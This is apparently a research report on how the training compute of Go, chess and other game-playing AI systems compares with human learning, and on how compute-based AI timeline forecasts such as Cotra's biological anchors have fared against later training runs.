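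AlphaZero's total is also uncertain. OpenAI's tally implies about 3.6e22 FLOP, but 5,000 chips running for 13 days would perform at least 1.7e23 FLOP. The tally came out before the fuller 2018 account of AlphaZero, so it may describe an earlier, shorter run. With the larger total, AlphaZero would have caught up after about 9.5e22 FLOP, less than a twofold reduction in compute even against the 40-day version.

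For Dota 2, Hernandez and Brown compared OpenAI Five with Rerun, which used a fifth of the compute and so had a ratio of 0.5 instead of 2.5. They warned that OpenAI Five used part of its compute to adapt to balance changes, which the game's developer released about every two weeks during the ten months of training. Rerun did not have to adapt to these changes. The training algorithm was essentially the same, so the fivefold saving came mostly from not having to work out how to train the system while training it.

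ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open copy of the AlphaGo Zero method, is a useful baseline because its hardware is public. It trained on 2,000 graphics chips for about two weeks and beat professional players, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). The chips were Nvidia V100s, which reach roughly 1e14 FLOP/s on low-precision numbers. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, put the run at 74 chip-years. At a third of top speed, that is

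74 × 3.15e7 seconds × 1e14 FLOP/s × 0.33 = 7.7e22 FLOP

or a ratio of 2.1.

### How KataGo saved a factor of fifty

David Wu built KataGo to find out how much of this computation was necessary. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo starts from random play and learns through self-play with tree search. It trained for 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 chip-years. Wu then ran three 400-game matches between KataGo and the finished ELF OpenGo under different time settings, and KataGo won 60% to 64% of the games in each.

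The two projects used the same type of chip, so comparing their chip-years gives about a 50-fold reduction in compute. Wu also compared how many times each program ran its network during self-play, adjusting for network size, and got about the same reduction. This second figure is approximate because he estimated ELF OpenGo's count from a sample of its games.

To find out which changes reduced the training compute, Wu did shorter training runs of about two days, each with one change removed, and measured how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

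| Change that Wu removed | Extra training time without it |
|---|---|
| Varying the depth of search from move to move | 1.37 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then hiding this from the network | 1.25 times |
| Giving the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65 times |
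| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |

The first change deals with a conflict in AlphaGo Zero's training loop. The network learns to predict the winner from a single result per game, which favors playing many quick games. But it learns to choose moves by imitating the search, which favors searching deeply, because a shallow search rarely improves on the network's own first guess. KataGo runs a full search of 600 simulations on a random quarter of its turns and a quick search of 100 on the rest, and it learns to choose moves only from the full searches. This averages 225 simulations a turn, compared with 1,600 for AlphaGo Zero. After two days, the full and quick searches increased to 1,000 and 200 simulations, for an average of 400.

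The second change helps the search find good moves that the network dislikes. AlphaGo Zero's method adds random noise to the network's suggestions, but one bad first evaluation can still make the search drop a promising move. KataGo gives every move that it tries at the top of the tree a minimum number of simulations:

√(2 × move's probability × simulations so far)

KataGo gives a move with a probability of 1% at least 4 or 5 simulations out of 1,000. Most of these moves are bad, so KataGo subtracts the forced simulations before the network learns from the search. Otherwise the network would learn to suggest moves that the program tried only because it was forced to.

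Each filter covers only a small patch of the board at a time. The board summary makes up for this by giving parts of the network the average and maximum of each signal across the whole board, so a fight in one corner can affect the recommended moves in another.

Predicting ownership, meaning who will end up with each of the 361 points, had the largest effect. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result of the game doesn't identify that corner as the cause, so the program has to be trained on many similar games to correct the mistake. A network that also predicts ownership gets a separate correction for each point, and the largest errors are in the corner it misjudged. Wu thinks the idea would work wherever an outcome is the sum of smaller events.

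The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the short runs understate the gains, since several changes were still becoming more useful when the runs ended, and he attributes some of the rest to differences in how the teams built their systems. The growth of the network probably explains more of the gap. KataGo began with a network of 6 blocks and 96 filters per layer, which takes about a twenty-fourth as much computation to run as the final one, and moved to a larger size three times during training. All the test runs also enlarged the network, so Wu could not use them to measure how much computation this saved.

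Go-specific knowledge accounts for only part of the improvement. The last two changes in the table depend on the rules of Go and together reduce the computation by a factor of about 2.6, while the other four reduce it by a factor of about 3.6. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) says the usefulness of those four also depends on the game, because the best way to divide computation between finishing long games of Go and searching more positions may not be best in chess.

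### KataGo's ratio at each stage

The chip method gives 1.5e21 FLOP for KataGo's 19 days. The number of positions it learned from gives a second estimate. Each of these positions had a full search, and for every full search there were on average three quick ones. In the later part of training that makes 1,000 + 3 × 200, or 1,600 simulations per position. The final network was the same size as the one in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, which takes 1.62e10 FLOP per pass, and it accounted for 101 million positions:

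101 million × 1,600 × 1.62e10 = 2.6e21 FLOP

The smaller networks add 1e21, for a total of 3.6e21. This is probably too high, because KataGo played at least half of its games on boards smaller than 19 by 19, and it searched less once one side had clearly lost. For the first two days, Wu counted about half as many network evaluations as this method gives.

Each row of the table gives the run's totals when KataGo moved on from one of its four network sizes. The ratio compares them with one person's 10,000 hours, or 3.6e22 FLOP.

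| Days of training | Games played | Rough strength | Compute so far (FLOP) | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.4 million | Strong or top amateur | 1e19 to 4e19 | 0.0004 to 0.001 |
| 1.75 | 1.0 million | Strong professional | 4e19 to 1e20 | 0.001 to 0.003 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 million | Superhuman | 5e20 to 1e21 | 0.015 to 0.03 |
| 19 | 4.2 million | Superhuman | 1.5e21 to 3.6e21 | 0.04 to 0.1 |

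Wu inferred these strengths from games against other programs, with 1,600 simulations a move, and he calls them rough. But even if he overestimated them by one row, KataGo learned to play like a professional with less than a thirtieth of the computation a person does in 10,000 hours of practice.

Uncertainty about how much the brain computes matters less for KataGo at professional strength than for the earlier systems. At 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, a person would perform 3.6e20 FLOP in 10,000 hours, at least 3.6 times KataGo's total. The ratio reaches one only if the brain runs at about that rate and a player uses only a tenth of the brain's computation for Go.

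The ratio can also go back up. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later networks had trained for more than 15,000 V100-equivalent days by 2022. That is about 4.3e22 FLOP, a ratio of 1.2, and about thirty times the compute of the run that beat ELF OpenGo, which took 513 V100-equivalent days. KataGo had already surpassed every human player before this additional training. The paper describes an attack that beats KataGo by exploiting its weaknesses, so a high rating against other programs doesn't guarantee that a program matches a professional's understanding of the game in every way.

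### Rebuilding AlphaGo in 2026

The most recent attempt to do all this cheaply is by Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical with AI coding tools. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*, he said that Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing, gave him about $10,000 worth. He spent about $4,000 on exploratory work and $3,000 on the final run. In *AutoGo*, the project's public code, Jang reports that his best network wins 77% of its games against the latest stable release of KataGo. He doesn't give the number of games or the thinking time, and nobody appears to have confirmed the result independently.

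At the 1e17 FLOP per dollar assumed earlier for AlphaGo Zero, $3,000 buys 3e20 FLOP, a ratio of 0.008. Newer chips perform more FLOP per dollar, so the true figure could be several times higher. Comparing dollars alone would overstate the improvement since 2017, because cheaper hardware lowers the cost of training without reducing the number of operations a method needs.

Jang's bot also learned from an existing AI. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang explained that the bot he had put online learned by playing against KataGo's networks, and that he was still checking whether his method worked from random play. The AutoGo website, however, describes the bot as "trained from self-play". As with the human games AlphaGo learned from, the ratio depends on whether we count the computation behind the training source. If the 4.3e22 FLOP behind KataGo's networks counts, the ratio for Jang's bot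 is at least 1.2. If it doesn't, the bot took about as little compute to train as KataGo had when it first became superhuman.

He did not claim to have found a better algorithm. He judged informally that several of KataGo's refinements stop mattering once a program has a strong opponent to learn from. He also found that varying the depth of search made little difference, although it had cut Wu's training compute by a factor of 1.37. Training first on small 9-by-9 boards did help, because a network quickly learns there how games end and can apply this to the full board. In his reading of DeepMind's results, AlphaGo Zero spent roughly its first 30 hours catching up with a network trained on human games, and practice on small boards could shorten that stage.

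### Fewer examples or less computation?

A method can reduce computation without reducing practice, and vice versa. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games and 1.3e22 FLOP to surpass the program that beat Lee Sedol. KataGo had also played 2.5 million games by day 7.5, when Wu judged its best network to be superhuman, but it had used only 5e20 to 1e21 FLOP, 13 to 26 times less than AlphaGo Zero. This reduction came mainly from using less computation per game.

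Some methods need less practice but more computation. The clearest figures are for image recognition, where Hernandez and Brown trained 16 networks until each matched AlexNet, the 2012 classifier. Practice here means passes through the same 1.28 million labelled pictures.

| Network | Passes through the pictures | Compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 12 | 1.4 |
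| ResNet-50 | 8 | 0.45 |
| ShuffleNet (first version) | 24 | 0.05 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.02 |

VGG-11 needed less than a seventh as many passes through the training pictures as AlexNet but used 40% more computation, because each picture took ten times as much computation to process. ShuffleNet needed three times as many passes as ResNet-50 but used about a ninth of the computation. EfficientNet-b0 needed the fewest passes and the least total computation. It needed 1/22 as many passes as AlexNet and half as much computation per pass, which gives the 44-fold reduction in computation that Hernandez and Brown reported as their main result.

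A game-playing program can use more computation and play fewer games by searching again from positions it has already seen. Jang took random positions from stored games and ran a new search on each with the latest network, so the network could learn better moves without playing another game. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this worked moderately well but was too complicated to include in the published code. The method is also limited because an improved program may never reach those old positions again, and learning the best moves there would then waste some of the network's capacity.

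In the identity from the previous section, re-searching old positions lowers the experience ratio and raises the training overhead, so the compute ratio rises or falls depending on which effect is larger. People seem to learn from relatively few games and use a lot of computation on each. On the estimates used earlier, Lee's brain performed 1.4e23 FLOP over 40,000 hours of practice, or about 2.9e18 FLOP for each of his 50,000 games, counting the time he spent studying. KataGo used 2e14 to 4e14 FLOP for each of its first 2.5 million games, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. A method that learned as much from a game as Lee did would greatly improve sample efficiency, but if it also needed as much computation per game as his brain, it would raise the compute ratio to one.

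### Skills other than Go

Different skills are easier to compare by the number of hours a person would have to practise for the ratio to equal one. This is the machine's training compute divided by 3.6e18 FLOP, the computation in one hour at 1e15 FLOP/s. The figures for images and translation use Hernandez and Brown's compute estimates and OpenAI's count for AlexNet.

| What the system learned | Training compute (FLOP) | Practice time with the same compute |
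|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, AlexNet (2012) | 4.7e17 | 8 minutes |
| Image recognition at the same level, EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 1.1e16 | 11 seconds |
| English to French, Seq2Seq | 4.0e19 | 11 hours |
| English to French at the same level, Transformer, three years later | 6.6e17 | 11 minutes |
| English to French, GNMT | 1.4e20 | 39 hours |
| English to French at the same level, Transformer, one year later | 1.6e19 | 4 hours |
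| Go at professional strength, KataGo | 4e19 to 1e20 | 11 to 28 hours |
| Chess above any human, AlphaZero | 5e21 to 1e22 | 1,400 to 2,800 hours |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 1.6e23 to 3.3e23 | 44,000 to 92,000 hours |

Nobody learns to translate into French in 11 hours, so the ratio for translation is far below one. If a person needs 1,000 hours of study, which is only a guess, the ratio was about 0.01 for Seq2Seq and 0.0002 for the later system that matched it. The comparison is loose because these systems reached the level of earlier programs, not people. They also learned from sentences people had translated, and the image classifiers learned from pictures people had labelled. As with AlphaGo, the totals leave out those people's own learning.

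The kind of feedback that a skill offers probably explains much of the difference. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Jang, gave an example. Suppose an untrained language model has to choose the next word from 100,000 possibilities. If somebody tells it the right word, it gains

log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits

of information. If it can only guess and hear whether it was right, it will be wrong 99,999 times out of 100,000 and gains on average about 0.0002 bits per guess. Translation and image recognition offer the first kind of feedback. A game that reports only the winner offers something close to the second, which is one reason that learning to play takes so much more computation. Tree search narrows the gap, because it gives the network a better answer for every move whether or not the program won.

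Differences between board games are smaller. The earlier estimate that Go took AlphaZero 35 times as much computation as chess uses the higher total for Go. The lower total, from OpenAI's tally, gives a factor of about 7. Wu's figure of 41 chip-years for AlphaZero's Go run supports the lower total, since it comes to about 3.9e22 FLOP if the chips ran at a third of their top speed. Go's larger board alone accounts for a factor of nearly six, so most of the sevenfold gap may come from the board rather than from a deeper difference in difficulty.

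On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang mentioned a 2021 study by Andy Jones that points the same way. Jones trained programs to play a board game on several board sizes and found that he could predict from the small boards how much compute a larger one would need. He also found that a program could make up for less training by searching more during play, so programs of the same strength can differ in training compute.

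### What laboratories could afford

The commonly quoted ratios come from a few showpiece systems whose creators chose both the game and the budget. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, performing the 3.6e22 FLOP in a person's 10,000 hours of learning on a computer would cost about $360,000. Any project that spent between $36,000 and $3.6 million on its final run would therefore have a ratio between 0.1 and 10, whatever it was learning. That was an ordinary budget for a large company's research demonstration in the late 2010s, so most of the first systems might have fallen in this range even if the computation in a human brain had nothing to do with the difficulty of the games.

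Jang comes closest to arguing this. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that being the first to do something always takes much more compute than catching up, because the first team wants a working result and has no reason to save compute. He thought the original AlphaGo team probably had plenty of compute and didn't need to worry about using it efficiently. He was explaining why Go programs now take less compute to train and did not mention human learning. Applying his point to the human comparison is an inference, but the evidence from Go supports it.

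Training compute for Go programs at or above the best human level ranges from about 5e20 FLOP for KataGo after a week to 3.3e23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero's longer run, a factor of more than 600. The game alone therefore doesn't determine how much compute a team uses. Some of the extra compute produced a stronger player, but the total also depended on DeepMind's budget, since nothing in Go required the run to end at 40 days. AlphaGo Zero was also the largest training run of its time, so the best-known ratio comes from an exceptional case.

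Large budgets don't fully explain the compute used for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. Both struggled to match the best professionals, and with the methods their teams had, a smaller budget would have produced a weaker player. Rerun used less compute, but it relied on what OpenAI had learned from the first run. No independent group has reduced the compute needed for Dota 2 or StarCraft II as Wu did for Go, so nobody knows how much of the original totals was necessary.

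Selection also keeps very high ratios out of the record. Hernandez and Brown point out that the first system to reach a new level usually depends on an advance that greatly reduced the compute needed. They guess that a scaled-up version of DQN, DeepMind's Atari system, might have needed at least a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go as well. AlphaGo used 1e20 FLOP, so that would be at least 1e23, more than any training run had used at the time. Nobody tried it, so there is no ratio for it. A ratio can be calculated for a skill only once someone has a method that needs a feasible amount of compute, and the first system's training compute is then likely to be near the most its team could obtain.

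## What have forecasters inferred from these ratios?

Forecasters have mostly used the game-playing systems to estimate how much computation it would take to train AI with much broader abilities. Their estimates start at about 1e24 FLOP, the computation one brain performs in 32 years, and go up by factors of ten to a thousand to allow for how slowly machines learn. Critics reply that a brain's computation is no guide to a machine's, or that the rapid growth in training compute is a bad sign for AI progress. By 2025 the largest training runs had reached several hundred times 1e24 FLOP, so some of these inferences can now be checked.

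### Running a brain for 300 years of Go

In 2018 Carey considered how much compute an AI would need if it worked like a human brain growing up. He took the 18 years of a childhood and multiplied them by the brain's rate of computation. He then raised an objection to his own figure, which is that AI systems learn more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to pass the program that beat Lee Sedol. At one hour a game, that is 285 years of play without a break, so he asked what it would cost to run something as complex as a brain for that long. At 1e15 FLOP/s the answer is

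2.5 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s = 9e24 FLOP

This total of 9e24 FLOP is nine times the computation in the 32-year human lifetime Cotra assumes, and about 700 times what AlphaGo Zero had used by that point. Carey's own total was a thousand times higher, at 9e27 FLOP, because he used a median estimate of 1e18 FLOP/s for the brain.

The calculation combines the number of games a very small network played with the computing rate of a very large one. It therefore assumes that a learner the size of a brain would need as many games as AlphaGo Zero did. Nobody has tested this for Go. Hilton and colleagues' results for StarPilot suggest that making a network larger may not, by itself, greatly reduce the practice it needs.

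The estimate also doesn't account for improvements that reduce the computation needed per game. KataGo became superhuman after about as many games as AlphaGo Zero and with far less computation, yet Carey's method gives 9e24 FLOP for both programs.

Carey thought his figure could be too low because a general intelligence has more to learn than a Go player. Such a system has to keep track of more interdependent things, and the link between its actions and their results is more complicated. He thought the figure could also be too high because a general system might start with existing knowledge, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with none. He said the original AlphaGo needed about a tenth as many games because it learned from human players. That comparison leaves out AlphaGo's self-play, which came to more games than AlphaGo Zero had played at the point he chose.

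His other reason for thinking the figure too high is that a simulated brain may do more arithmetic than the brain uses for thinking. This applies to his 1e18 FLOP/s, which would be enough to simulate every neuron in fairly fine detail, but much less to Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s.

Carey didn't claim to know whether human-level AI would arrive before or after this milestone. As a simpler test, he suggested asking whether human-level AI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. Anyone who thought it was further away should expect it to take more than six years. Another 300,000-fold rise in training compute, like the one between those two systems, would reach 4.8e28 FLOP.

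### From one lifetime to a thousand

To turn the lifetime anchor into a forecast, Cotra supposed that it was the right measure and asked how much less efficiently a machine would learn than a human brain. She had four reasons for settling on a factor of 1,000, though she called the figure somewhat arbitrary.

Her main evidence from games is the amount of experience that AI systems need. She cited OpenAI Five's 200 lifetimes of play and AlphaStar's 10,000, along with GPT-3's training on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read. She saw no reason to expect larger systems to need much less experience.

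If each of these lifetimes took 1e24 FLOP, the totals would be 1e26 for GPT-3, 2e26 for OpenAI Five and 1e28 for AlphaStar. Her estimate of 1e27 is in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. But a network uses 1e24 FLOP per lifetime of experience only if it does as much computation per second as a brain, and none of these networks did. GPT-3's training used 3.14e23 FLOP, about a third of the computation in one human lifetime. Spread over 100 billion seconds of reading, that is about 3e12 FLOP/s, or 0.3% of the brain's rate. The experience ratios support a factor of 1,000 only if one already assumes that a transformative model must be about as large as a brain.

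In her other hypotheses, Cotra allows for a transformative model that does ten times as much computation per second as a brain. A larger network has more parameters and so needs more training data. Making a model ten times larger therefore raises its training compute about a hundredfold, which is another reason she expected a larger penalty on training than on running the model.

She also drew on Paul Christiano's comparison of human technology with its natural counterparts. In the several examples he looked at, human-made things typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as the natural version, but only 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. Cotra thought training a brain was more like manufacturing it than running it. Go is a counterexample, since KataGo became superhuman with less than a thirtieth of the computation a person performs in 10,000 hours. It learned only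 one game, though, and it copied a method DeepMind had already found.

Finally, evolution may have given babies a head start, such as an intuitive grasp of faces, language and solid objects. Researchers would have to build this into a machine by trial and error or let the machine use extra computation to learn it. A head start is also one reason people need less practice than AlphaStar, so counting both this and the evidence about experience in full would count the same disadvantage twice.

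### Ruling out what companies could already afford

Even with the factor of 1,000, Cotra's hypothesis gave a substantial chance that a transformative model would need less compute than AlphaStar, because her uncertainty around 1e27 FLOP was wide. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train. Many companies could have paid that or far more, and a transformative model would have repaid them many times over. Since nobody had trained one, she concluded that it probably couldn't be done so cheaply.

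She put this into numbers by reducing the probability of the lower amounts of compute:

1. She removed all the probability below 1e23 FLOP, AlphaStar's total.
2. She left the probability above 1e27 FLOP alone. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a run of that size would have cost $10 billion.
3. Between the two, she reduced the discount steadily for each factor of ten. At 1e24 FLOP a quarter of the original probability survives, at 1e25 half, and at 1e26 three-quarters.
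4. She scaled up what was left so that it again added to 100%.

This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. As a simplified example, suppose that 10% of the original probability lay below 1e23 FLOP, 40% was spread evenly between 1e23 and 1e27, and 50% lay above. The discount removes all of the 10% and half of the 40%, or 30% in total. Of the remaining 70%, 20 points lie below 1e27, so after scaling, the chance that less than 1e27 FLOP would be enough is 29%, down from 50%. The 1e27 FLOP that people quote as her lifetime estimate is therefore the median before the discount, and the distribution she used in her forecast has a higher median.

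Cotra treated the loss of probability as evidence against the hypothesis. She described it as almost a factor of two, although losing 30% reduces the odds by only a factor of about 1.4. She then gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%, so it adds only about 1.4 percentage points to the chance that less than 1e27 FLOP would be enough. Three hypotheses about scaling up ordinary neural networks received a combined 65%, and their median estimates ran from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP. She gave 10% to a hypothesis based on the size of the human genome, 10% to the evolution estimate of 1e41 FLOP, and 10% to the possibility that even this would be too little.

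Cotra also used AlphaStar to judge the high estimates. She put the combined brain activity of all our ancestors at roughly 3e24 FLOP every second, so AlphaStar's training used about as much computation as 0.03 seconds of evolution. If machine learning were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first tiny animals with neurons. The inference that machine learning is more efficient than evolution is much safer than the one from human lifetimes, because even if her estimate for evolution were off by a factor of a million, AlphaStar would still have used a tiny fraction of that computation.

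The discount depends on companies recognizing good investments. Later evidence suggests that people outside the field badly underestimated AI spending. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion that Yudkowsky started in December 2025, one participant recalled that Cotra's report had forecast training runs costing $1 billion in 2025. In 2022, superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and didn't expect a $100 million run until 2030. The same participant said that Open Philanthropy's advisers had earned unusually good returns by betting on faster AI progress than markets expected. If investors were that far off, the lack of a $100 million training run in 2020 is weaker evidence that one wouldn't have worked.

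### If somebody found the brain's own algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about brain-like AI, thinks the lifetime anchor would deserve much more weight if human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and if somebody eventually works out that algorithm, which nobody understands yet. Byrnes does not fully believe these assumptions, but he argues that Cotra's reasons for scepticism fail if they are true.

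The long practice that AlphaStar and GPT-3 needed would then not show how much experience a machine needs if it learns the way a brain does. Such a machine should need about as much as a brain. The affordability discount would also fail, since no company can pay to train an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

Byrnes also disputes the factor of 1,000. Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s estimate already converts what neurons do into computer arithmetic, so he thinks a further penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. He uses energy as an example. If chips perform 5e9 FLOP per joule, running 1e15 FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts, which is 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. He argues that it would be wrong to multiply that by another 1,000 because human technology is generally less efficient than nature.

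Byrnes expects the real factor to be well below one, because an engineer who understands what a group of neurons does can often program the result directly. For example, some circuits in the nervous system use perhaps 30 neurons to produce a repeating rhythm, which a programmer can write as a sine function in one line. On this view, he considers it plausible (a chance of more than 25%) that training a transformative model would cost less than $10 million once people understood the algorithm and had spent a few years refining it.

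A run like this might still take a long time. AlphaStar performed about 1e23 FLOP in 44 days, so the same hardware would need 440 days for 1e24 FLOP. Adding chips shortens the run only if many copies of the learner can practise at once and combine what they learn, as AlphaStar and AlphaGo Zero could. It is unknown whether a brain-like algorithm could do this, because a student has to learn some things in order.

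Byrnes and Cotra disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cotra puts 5% weight on being able to train a transformative model with this little compute using the algorithms of 2020 plus a few years of further work. Byrnes asks what would follow from a discovery that her estimate leaves out. They differ on how likely such a discovery is before companies build a transformative model by scaling up existing methods. The game ratios can't settle this, because they all come from neural networks of the existing kind.

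### Objections to using brains at all

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejects every version of the comparison. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and computers use energy in very different ways. He argues that they also use computation in very different ways, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know so little about how either one uses it.

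In his own account, the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing power follows a trend that anyone can plot. The computing power required falls as knowledge grows, so any estimate that holds the method fixed will be too high by an amount nobody can calculate.

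The history of Go supports Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two or three years. He wrote that if this had been true in the past, a team with only the techniques of 2006 could have matched professional Go players with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. That is very hard to believe, since Hernandez and Brown guessed that even DQN, a method from well after 2006, might have needed at least a thousand times as much. The ratio of machine to human compute has also changed each time somebody improved the method.

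The 20-watt comparison is less convincing as a reason to ignore computation altogether. Using more electricity does not by itself make a model more capable, but researchers have repeatedly made models more capable by training them with more compute, in Go as well as in language, so compute at least partly determines what a trained system can do. It doesn't follow that a brain's total is the right amount, and the wide spread of ratios for Go alone is a good reason to doubt it.

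One of Yudkowsky's own predictions has held up poorly. He mostly suspected that the GPT design, if scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3. In his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander found that scaling had mostly continued to work and that no new approach had replaced it. But Yudkowsky had also said that Cotra's median date of about 2050 was too late, and by 2026 most forecasters agreed with him. In the December 2025 discussion, Yudkowsky called his critique "clearly correct in retrospect".

 

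Another participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* doubted that Yudkowsky's predicted dates had held up better than Cotra's, since in 2017 Yudkowsky had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030.

### Faster growth as bad news

Many readers took OpenAI's 2018 tally, with AlphaGo Zero at the top, as a sign that very capable AI was near. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that it could just as easily mean the opposite. People already knew how much AI had improved since 2012, so if compute had grown much faster than they thought, each increase in compute had produced less improvement than they thought. Someone who assumed that compute doubled every two years would have expected about a sixfold rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, but the actual rise was 300,000-fold. He also argued that growth that fast was too expensive to last, so progress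 should slow soon.

Garfinkel considered one reply, which relies on the kind of comparison this report makes. It assumes that a certain amount of compute would be enough to match the brain, that this amount will become available before growth slows, and that having it would be nearly enough to train systems able to do much of what people do. Faster growth would then bring those systems sooner. He thought it very hard to make all three assumptions convincing. Even if they held, he argued, the tally would only change the date by which people expect to reach the threshold, perhaps from ten years away to five, and would be no evidence that the threshold exists.

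The game ratios help least with the last step, because they exist only for games where somebody had already found a method that worked.

Garfinkel was right that the growth in training compute could not last. Compute rose elevenfold a year in OpenAI's trend, but has risen 3.6-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI data cited by Astral Codex Ten. He was less right that the results would disappoint. Progress remained fast, partly because better algorithms made up for slower growth in compute.

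### Checking against the largest training runs

As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was about 5e26 FLOP, for xAI's language model Grok 4. That is 500 times the computation in a human lifetime and about 3,000 times AlphaGo Zero's total. The table compares the forecasters' figures with the largest training runs. Its dates are approximate and do not refer to particular models. They assume that training compute grows 3.6 times a year, starting from GPT-3 for the years before 2025 and from Grok 4 after that.

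| Figure | FLOP | When the largest run reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's lifetime anchor, unadjusted | 1e24 | 2021 |
| Carey's Go milestone, brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | 9e24 | Early 2023 |
| Carey's 18-year childhood, brain at 1e18 FLOP/s | 5.7e26 | Late 2025 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor times 1,000 | 1e27 | Early 2026 |
| Carey's Go milestone, brain at 1e18 FLOP/s | 9e27 | Late 2027 |
| Lowest median among Cotra's neural network hypotheses | 1e31 | About 2033 |

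Carey calculated that the largest training runs would pass his childhood milestone by about the end of 2021 if OpenAI's trend continued, but they took about four years longer.

Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so testing them against later models requires adjusting for better algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, as the Epoch AI data suggest, five years of progress made each FLOP about 240 times as useful. Grok 4's training would then be equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP in 2020 terms. At the 30% a year that Cotra assumed, it would be equivalent to about 1.9e27. Either way, companies had passed 1e27 FLOP by 2025, and world economic growth had not jumped towards 30% a year.

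This is only mild evidence against the lifetime anchor, because Cotra's uncertainty was so wide that even a 5,000-fold increase over AlphaStar's compute rules out fairly little of the hypothesis. About half of the anchor's original probability lay below 1e27 FLOP, and Cotra had already removed 30 percentage points of that half because of AlphaStar. Applying her rule again removes at least the other 20. If the other hypotheses lost nothing, the anchor's weight would fall from 5% to about 3.6%.

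GPT-3 and its successors also tested the version of the hypothesis that Cotra found most plausible. That version required a model much smaller than a brain, running at 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, that could learn from feedback arriving within seconds. GPT-3 ran at about 1e12 FLOP per subjective second and learned by predicting the next token. Language models have since become far more capable, but these gains took hundreds of times more compute than one human lifetime.

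The anchors mattered less to Cotra's forecast than her assumption about algorithms. Her report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 summary on Astral Codex Ten. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. In his 2026 review, Alexander reported that she had predicted spending and hardware prices fairly well, but that effective compute, which combines hardware and better algorithms, had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she assumed. A later version of her model by Tom Davidson gave a median of 2043. John Crox put the newer growth figures into it in 2025 and got 2030.

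Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet at image classification halved every 16 months, and then assumed a slower rate. Hernandez and Brown's Go example and KataGo both showed much faster progress. The rate for frontier models lies between those for images and Go, so neither narrow task gave a reliable rate for general models. A forecaster who had used Go alone would have expected AI to arrive too soon.

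Alexander also found that dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days barely changed the forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply, objects that estimating the compute needed for human-level AI was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. There isn't yet enough evidence to tell who is right. Alexander's corrected date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now expect, but those forecasts could be wrong.

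Some forecasters have since based their estimates on measurements of AI systems instead of the brain. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model estimated the compute needed to automate programming from "time horizons", meaning the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by the time they take a human expert. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems and where Ajeya Cotra now works, produces these measurements. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post from March 2026, Cotra wrote that her January forecasts about software engineering already felt much too conservative.

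## Do ratios measured on games carry over to long, open-ended tasks?

Ratios measured on games carry over to long, open-ended tasks only to a limited extent. Researchers can train small systems on one game and predict fairly well how strong a system with ten or a hundred times the compute will be, but they can't make such predictions from one kind of task to another. Networks of the same size can need thousands of times more training on one task than on another, and no theory predicts the factor. Long, open-ended work, such as running a research project, also lacks several features that make games easy to learn by trial and error.

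### What games offer that most work does not

A computer can run a game exactly, and far faster than people play it. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) wrote the rules of Hex to run on a graphics chip, which typically played 32,000 games at once. His program learned to play perfectly on a 9-by-9 board in under three hours on one chip. Most work has no such simulator. If each of the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run had been a task lasting one day, a thousand copies of the program working in parallel would have needed more than 13 years.

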